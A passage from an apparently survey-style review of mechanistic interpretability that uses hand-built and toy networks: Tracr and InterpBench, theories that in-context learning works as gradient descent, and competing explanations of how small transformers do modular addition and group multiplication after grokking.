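The first line marks every "x" with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the values are:

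| Position | Symbol | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 2/4 |

This is nearly the operation in the first layer of the parity transformer, where uniform attention found the fraction of ones.

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. It translates each operation separately into a feedforward or attention block, and arranges the blocks in layers so that every operation comes after those it depends on. It then gives each variable its own slots in the list of numbers that the transformer stores at every position, and finally fills in the weight matrices.

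For this program, the list has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The weights of the first feedforward layer write 1 into the is_x slot if the symbol is "x" and 0 otherwise. In the next attention layer, one set of weights gives equal attention to the current position and all earlier ones, while another reads the is_x slot and writes the average into the frac_prevs slot. The network also has an attention layer at the start and a feedforward layer at the end that do nothing, because the architecture always alternates the two.

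### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Anyone who has the program can easily read a compiled network like this, because each variable has its own place, most weights are zero, and there is no layer normalisation. Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and they often store many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers, an arrangement called superposition.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix to shorten each position's list of numbers while keeping the computation as close as possible to the original. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. They were less tidy than the originals, but they still implemented a program that a person had written.

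*InterpBench* (2024) went further by letting training choose the weights. It started from known mechanisms, most of them generated with Tracr, and trained ordinary transformers to follow them. The training procedure ran the network on two inputs, replaced the activity of one part during the first run with its activity from the second, and adjusted the weights until the output changed as the known mechanism implied. This alone did not reliably produce the intended mechanism, because other parts of the network could still influence the answer. A stricter version also trained those other parts to have no effect, and it worked. The result was a set of 86 small transformers with learned weights and known mechanisms.

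The developers then used the set to compare tools that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. ACDC did substantially better than Subnetwork Probing and was statistically indistinguishable from a version of Edge Attribution Patching. The developers acknowledged that the transformers are very small and that each carries out only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. These transformers were also trained to use a mechanism their trainers chose, while ordinary training allows any mechanism that gives the right answers.

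### Casper's puzzles

For a 2023 blog series that criticised interpretability research, Stephen Casper trained two networks to label data according to secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules by examining the networks. One was an image network trained on the MNIST digits, and the other was a single-layer transformer. Casper acknowledged that these were still toy problems, but argued that a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task that the people explaining it had not chosen.

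Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles that year. They solved the image puzzle by finding that the label depended on how closely an image resembled a template of the digit 1, and Casper confirmed the rule. They also published an analysis of the transformer.

The puzzles stop solvers from trying several tasks and reporting only the one that works, which was Casper's most serious complaint. Some selection remains, because Casper chose rules with short descriptions. The secret answer to each puzzle was only the labelling rule. Training determined how each network computed its labels, and Casper had no answer key for that mechanism. A solver could in principle guess the rule from labelled examples without looking inside the network, so finding the correct rule is only indirect evidence that the solver's account of the mechanism is right.

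### Marking a tool against its own assumptions

Testing interpretability tools on networks with known mechanisms can also be circular, because the networks may share the tool's assumptions. Suppose a developer believes that networks store each variable in a separate direction, and builds a tool that looks for such directions. The tool will do very well on Tracr's networks, because Tracr stores variables that way. This result shows that the tool works when the developer's belief is true, but not whether the belief is true of trained networks. InterpBench reduces this problem because its networks learn how to store their variables during training. But its mechanisms still consist of a definite set of parts, with everything else trained to be irrelevant, and tools like ACDC search for such a set. The tools could rank differently on large models if the mechanisms there are more diffuse. Simulated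 data for testing sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, raise the same problem.

The standard reply is that researchers have no other way to test interpretability tools. Lindner and colleagues argue that the lack of known answers has held interpretability back, because nobody can tell whether an explanation of an ordinary network is correct. If two tools explain the same language model differently, a researcher who doesn't know the true explanation can't check either one. InterpBench adds that a tool that can't find the mechanism in its small networks won't give faithful results on leading language models.

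The reply justifies using these networks to reject bad tools, but it is less convincing as a defence of using them to rank good ones. The claim that nothing else can score a tool is also too strong. Casper listed several other tests: whether an explanation predicts a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, whether it guides an edit that has the intended effect, and whether a simpler program built from it can replace the network. None of these requires a known mechanism, so researchers can apply them to networks that weren't designed to be explained. A wrong explanation can sometimes pass these tests, so there is good reason to use handcrafted networks too, preferably ones built by people who don't share the tool developer's assumptions.

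## Linear regression from examples: a hand-built explanation tried on language models

Researchers have also used hand-written weights to propose an explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. If a prompt gives the English translations of "maison" and "chat" and then ends with "chien", a language model such as GPT-3 can follow the pattern and answer "dog". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so the examples don't affect its answers to prompts that leave them out.

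In-context learning is hard to study in a language model because nobody knows every task that its training text contained. The model might learn a task from the examples in its prompt, or it might only recognise one it learned in training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) therefore used a toy task for which they could generate all the data.

### Random linear functions

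A linear function multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. For each prompt, Garg and colleagues drew 20 random weights and used them to calculate outputs for a series of random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers. The prompt showed these inputs with their outputs and ended with a new input, whose output the transformer had to predict. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it only on such prompts, with no text, using 64 at a time for 500,000 steps, which amounts to 32 million different functions.

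Researchers know the best possible answer for this task. Twenty examples are normally enough to determine 20 unknown weights, and least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear function to data, recovers them exactly. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorisation cannot explain this. Even if the transformer had stored all 32 million functions and picked the closest one, its error would have been about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did almost as well as the original, although picking the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

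The transformer had not learned least squares in full generality, though. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have made no error. Tripling the function's weights instead raised the transformer's error to only 0.0278.

Other transformers learned harder families of functions from examples. On small random decision trees, one reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, while XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, reached 0.62. The transformer had an advantage because it had been trained on trees of the same kind. Garg and colleagues showed that transformers can be trained to learn functions from examples, but did not settle how far language models do anything similar.

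### A gradient step in one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. They suggested that a transformer treats the examples in the prompt as training data and uses them to train a small linear model inside itself, and they wrote down weights that do this.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of an input x<sub>i</sub> and an output y<sub>i</sub>, and the small model has weights w. Its prediction is w · x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Its loss on the examples is

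L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by −(η/N) Σ (w · x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>) x<sub>i</sub>. If w starts at zero, the term w · x<sub>i</sub> vanishes, and the new weights are (η/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>. The prediction for the query, the new input at the end of the prompt, is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>query</sub>)

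An attention layer can compute the same sum. From the contents of each position, it calculates three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. To update the last position, it scores each example by multiplying that position's query by the example's key, then adds up the examples' values, each multiplied by its score. If the weights make x<sub>i</sub> the key, y<sub>i</sub> the value and x<sub>query</sub> the query, and multiply the total by η/N, the layer outputs exactly the prediction above.

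For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a rate of 0.4:

| Key x | Value y | Score: key × query | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6. Gradient descent gives the same result. The step changes the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and 2 × 3 = 6. This is also the right answer, since both pairs fit y = 2x.

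The answer is right only because the rate suits these inputs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which fit the same rule, a rate of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4 and a prediction of 12. A trained layer has to use a rate that works well on average for its training data, so it will do badly on much larger inputs.

The construction differs from ordinary attention by leaving out softmax, an operation that turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In the example, attention with softmax would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, which could not reach 6 without further rescaling. Attention without softmax is called linear attention.

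### How closely trained networks matched

Next, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions, with ten examples per prompt and ten numbers per input. They compared it on 10,000 new functions with their hand-written layer, which used the best learning rate they could find. The two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way.

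After a simple rescaling, the trained weights visibly had the same pattern as the hand-written ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked equally well. This is good evidence that the trained layer uses the same method as the hand-written one, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods but are unlikely to have matching weights by accident.

The match depended on the setup:

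- *Softmax.* A layer with softmax and one attention head could not match gradient descent. Adding a second head helped a lot, because subtracting one head's output from the other's cancelled much of the distortion, but the match was still less exact.
- *Position of the answers.* Each input shared a position with its output, whereas in text a question and its answer occupy different positions. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer network learned to bring them together in its first layer and then matched one gradient step. It needed softmax in the first layer and took about ten times as long to train.
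- *Variety of training tasks.* Layers that trained on very few functions did not match the construction. The match was almost perfect with more than 2,048.

Deeper networks did better than one ordinary gradient step per layer. They matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, which also transforms the inputs so that each step makes more progress. For a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit a separate learning rate and transformation strength for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the two sets of weights no longer worked. The explanation therefore became more flexible as the network grew, and the evidence for it became weaker.

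*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the close match for a single layer. It proves that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one gradient step on this kind of task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, adds the condition that the inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution. A well-trained layer therefore had few alternatives to this solution. Training did find it, whereas training did not find the hand-written solution to parity, but researchers had removed the parts of the transformer that would have allowed other solutions.

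Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. They also hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms.

### The claim about GPT models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that in-context learning in real language models is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights.

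Their argument also starts by dropping softmax. The contribution of the examples to the attention output is then Σ v<sub>i</sub> (k<sub>i</sub> · q), where k<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are their keys and values and q is the query. This equals a matrix built from the keys and values, multiplied by q, so the examples have the same effect as adding that matrix to the layer's weights. But this holds for any keys and values, so it does not show that the added matrix lowers a loss, as a gradient step would.

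Dai and colleagues therefore ran experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For each of six text classification tasks, they compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, putting the examples in the prompt also corrected an average of 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods also changed the output of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions, with average similarity scores of 0.186 and 0.225, respectively, on a scale where 1 means identical.

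The accuracy figures suggest that fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt are less alike. On one task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in the prompt. Two nearly identical methods should have helped by similar amounts. A method that gets 92.7% of all cases right will also get right most of the cases that another method does, whatever its mechanism.

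Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found problems with the similarity scores. Dai and colleagues had normalised the outputs in a way that would give two unrelated random changes of a certain size a score of 0.25, higher than either GPT model's average. Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure and applied it to a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. The untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model did better on three of the five.

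They also pointed out that in fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards through the network. But when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A version of gradient descent with the same limit resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average corrected score from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

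### Tests on LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the toy results show only that, for a given task, some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the examples. In their view, the results don't support the claim that in-context learning in any pretrained language model is equivalent to gradient descent, because the results rest on unrealistic assumptions.

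One assumption concerns training. The toy transformers train on thousands or millions of prompts of exactly the kind used to test them, each a set of pairs followed by a query. A language model trains on ordinary text and develops the ability to learn from examples without being trained for it directly.

Shen and colleagues also doubted that real models contain anything like the hand-written weights. In a language model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the key and query weights zero, but the real weights are much less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples without explaining how the model would obtain that number. And GPT-J, another language model, kept its ability to learn from examples while its weights kept changing during training, so a single special setting of the weights can't explain the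 ability.

The sparsity argument is the weakest of these. A network can store the same information in rotated coordinates, where few weights are zero, and still do the same computation. The training argument is more serious because it removes the main reason to expect the toy solution to appear in a language model.

Their other objection was that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, because it averages over the examples. With the conflicting examples (1, 2) and (1, 4), a step from a weight of zero at a learning rate of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.5 whichever comes first. But language models often give different answers when the order of the examples changes.

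Shen and colleagues tested the effect of example order on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic. They prompted LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders. Order mattered much more in the prompt than in fine-tuning, even when they fine-tuned in small batches, where order can have some effect. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same difference.

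This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but some of the difference may come from reading left to right. Gradient descent that takes the disagreeing examples one at a time, at the same rate, gives a weight of 2.5 in one order and 2 in the other. *Beyond the Black Box* reports analyses in which attention that looks only at earlier positions performs this one-at-a-time gradient descent, which may never reach the best solution. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that models that read left to right are more sensitive to order than models that can look in both directions.

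In a wider comparison, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from four text tasks, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model was usually more accurate with the examples in its prompt. On AGNews, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69%. With only one example, the two methods had similar accuracy, but the version of gradient descent that came closest to prompting differed between tasks.

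They also compared the model's ten most probable words. These overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. But they also overlapped little between most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training times, so a low overlap alone does not show that in-context learning is something other than gradient descent.

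The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning the language model. They provide less evidence about the mechanism that von Oswald and colleagues proposed, in which the transformer trains a much smaller model inside itself. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning a single set of weights in one layer. They again found a gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, but acknowledged that they could not search every possible location. They also summarise results from Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showing that, even in the toy task, small transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones more like least squares.

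### Treating a prompt as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) later supported the idea with a more general result. It proved that a prompt's effect on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of the feedforward layer that follows attention. Unlike the earlier results, this holds with softmax.

A case with single numbers shows why. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and adding examples to the prompt changes that input from 2 to 4. The output rises from 6 to 12. Leaving the input at 2 and changing the weight from 3 to 6 would give the same output. With lists of numbers, the smallest weight change that works is

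ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention output without the examples, a′ is the output with them, and aᵀ is a written as a row.

Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes, as the prompt grows, as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since one can invent a loss for which any sequence of changes counts as gradient steps. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, so it cannot distinguish models that learn from examples from models that don't. They think the useful part is that each step measures how much a new piece of the prompt affects the output. With linear attention and suitable weights, the steps become those of the earlier construction.

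Their main experiments used transformers trained on simulated linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to more of the transformer, and its main experiments used the same kind of training. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) applied the idea to two real language models, Gemma 3 1B and Falcon 7B, and reproduced the effect of a prompt almost exactly by changing the weights. In the toy construction, one new set of weights works for every query. The method used on the language models does not directly give such a set, and fitting new weights to each query is quite different from learning a task.

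### What language models do with examples

Language models can do the toy task itself. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 pairs of numbers in their prompts and found that they predicted linear functions well. On one data set, Claude 3 came third out of 31 methods, just behind two forms of linear regression. This supports a forecast about what large models can do, but doesn't show how they do it.

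Research on the internals of language models has concentrated on function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task, produced by a small group of attention heads at the end of the prompt. If researchers add it to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, the model still tends to carry out the task. Von Oswald and colleagues had suggested that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, might be a special case of their gradient mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) switched off each kind of head on 19 language tasks and concluded that the heads that produce function vectors contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

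Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, that the function vector for a prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. The toy construction also adds one term for each example. However, attention always adds up contributions from different positions, so a sum is not evidence of gradient descent.

In the construction, an example gets more weight in the sum when its input lines up with the query. In Gemma, later examples generally received more attention, which would help explain why order matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed clear and ambiguous examples of a task, the heads also attended more to the clear ones. An example that turns "A" into "A" is ambiguous because it could mean either "copy the letter" or "make it a capital", while one that turns "b" into "B" is clear. The preference for clear examples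 grew when the model could use earlier examples to interpret later ones. Swapping the keys of the two kinds of example changed the preference, so it did not come from their positions alone.

Other studies have found mechanisms for particular tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which every answer is one too high. It traced the extra 1 to a group of heads that pick it up from the examples and apply it to the new problem, and found similar heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that seem to continue abstract patterns rather than repeat particular words. These results do not rule out a gradient step somewhere in the network, but researchers did not need one to explain them.

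Theorists have continued to study linear attention on simulated regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a version with even fewer parameters, and *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) solves another version exactly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) recommends the task as well suited to its field's methods of analysis. Ease of analysis is a good reason for a mathematician to study the task, but it doesn't show whether language models work the same way. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for the simple functions on which in-context learning succeeds.

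The construction proves that an attention layer can carry out gradient descent, and the comparison of weights is strong evidence that some small trained networks do so. To extend the claim to language models, researchers would need to test those models directly. They could start with number pairs, because gradient descent with a fixed learning rate produces characteristic errors, such as answering 12 where least squares gives 6. If a language model made the same errors, researchers could alter the attention heads responsible and check whether the errors changed as expected for a gradient step.

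## Modular addition: a fully explained network and its larger relatives

Researchers have also tested a small transformer's mechanism for modular addition directly on language models. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. A modulus of P allows only P² questions, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

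### Memorising first, generalising later

The task became popular because of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fit its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no hint that 4 comes after 3. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and approached full accuracy there only after nearly a million.

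The length of the delay depended heavily on the setup. For this run, the researchers switched off weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In another experiment, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the minimum size needed for generalisation. With more data, accuracy on the training and test questions rose roughly together. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

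Power and colleagues recommended these tables as a test bed because the experiments can be repeated quickly on one graphics processor. They noted that the effect was much stronger than anything seen on natural data. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark later produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, they did this by controlling the size of the starting weights. Grokking can therefore occur outside toy tasks, but these experiments don't show that it is common in ordinary training.

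### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out to explain what a network learns when it groks. Their main example was a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs. They concluded that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, in three steps:

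1. The network converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times that the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle.
2. The attention layer and hidden units multiply these values and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

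3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise. Wrapping around needs no extra work, because a full turn leaves an angle where it was.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each increase of 1 is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2.

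The second column of the table shows the resulting scores. The third shows the scores for k = 2, where consecutive numbers are 144° apart.

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but the nearest wrong answers score only 0.691 lower. Those wrong answers are far from the right one on the second frequency's circle, so adding the scores from both circles widens the gap to 2.5.

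With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(360°/113), or 0.998, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap between the two scores grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

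### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the layer that encodes the inputs, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. A sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these five frequencies, with fitted weights, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

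A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network uses, so they also altered the network and measured its loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the five-frequency formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
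| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything the explanation left out improved the network's performance, which suggests that the removed parts were noise.

The researchers also used this explanation to study what happened before the network generalised. On copies of the network saved during training, they calculated two progress measures: restricted loss, which is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss, which is the loss on the training data when those five are removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training data without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was already coming to rely on the rotation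 method, though its test loss hardly changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues had found similar hidden progress on sparse parity.

These measures can't serve as an early warning, because a researcher has to know the final frequencies to calculate them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the drop would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later theory that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one, in which weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. The theory made successful predictions, including "ungrokking", where a network loses its ability to generalise.

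### A second algorithm, or the same one

Within months, other researchers found networks that this analysis did not seem to fit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, so it could not multiply them together. These networks still learned the task. Zhong and colleagues called the method used by Nanda's network the Clock, and proposed that the fixed-attention networks used a different method, the Pizza.

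The Pizza method also places the inputs on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint between 216° and 288° lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling this gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 2. Hidden units can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

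The first factor makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are. Both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 give 2 modulo 5. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. Inputs on opposite sides of the circle are worse, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles mostly solves this. One fixed-attention network got 32.8% of questions right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

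In that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention between the two designs, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

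Zhong and colleagues' main comparison covered only networks whose inputs formed nearly perfect circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The inputs of some other networks lay along lines or on three-dimensional curves, and they left these networks for later work.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms. McCracken and colleagues examined networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They found that each first-layer unit roughly adds two waves of the same frequency, one that depends on a and one that depends on b, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Such a unit is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and several units together narrow the choice to one. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem,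 which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. The networks do something similar with approximate groups instead of exact remainders.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed all the units with the same frequency as a group. They did this in hundreds of networks, including a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both published networks, over 99% of the variance in the units' inputs lay in a flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise in practice.

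If they are right, the 2023 account needs correcting in its second step, where the network combines the inputs, but the waves, frequencies and final scoring would remain. Multiplication in the attention layer is not necessary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network can get the right answer by adding two waves and cutting off negative totals, with a probability that approaches 1 as it gains hidden units. But the case for a single algorithm depends on the assumption that every unit adds two simple waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used only one group of training settings for each design, so their results don't show how the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside did the task.

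### Three explanations for shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. Under addition modulo 113, the numbers 0 to 112 form what mathematicians call a group, a set whose members combine in pairs to give members of the same set, with every combination reversible. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

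*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation method to every finite group. One can write each shuffle as a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The simplest systems of matrices that do this are called irreducible representations. For modular addition they are rotations, one kind for each frequency, so the Clock is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that their networks look up the two matrices, multiply them and compare the product with each possible answer. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest cut the test loss by 70%. Networks with different random starting weights used different representations, so studying one network did not show which ones another would use.

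*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same setup but, apart from a trivial case, found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, the units seemed to check simple facts, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Each of the two shuffles contributes a number to the unit, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the numbers cancel if and only if the fact is true. The 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any shuffle. The set of shuffles that share such a fact is called a coset.

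Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. More than 99.2% of the units responded to cosets. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Their account also implied that a unit would work better if it didn't discard negative totals, and the loss did fall when they replaced each total with its absolute value. They argued that cosets explained most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence equally well.

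Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. They also proposed a stricter test, in which an explanation must justify shortcuts for proving a network's minimum accuracy without trying every question. They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles and turned the explanations into programs that calculate such guarantees. The program based on cosets could not guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every question, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks.

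Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only about half of their networks. They also noted that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the fault may lie in how it was translated into a proof. More worryingly, when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before. Such interventions can therefore rule out a wrong explanation but only weakly support a right one.

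*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that for any finite group, under idealised training on the whole table, each unit becomes associated with a single irreducible representation. This supports what Chughtai and colleagues observed in individual units. But it took three teams to get this far, even though the network has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, and the first two teams had both supported their explanations by removing parts of the network.

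### Addition inside language models

Ordinary addition includes modular addition, because the last digit of a sum is the sum of the numbers' last digits modulo 10. A language model might therefore use something like the rotation method for part of the calculation.

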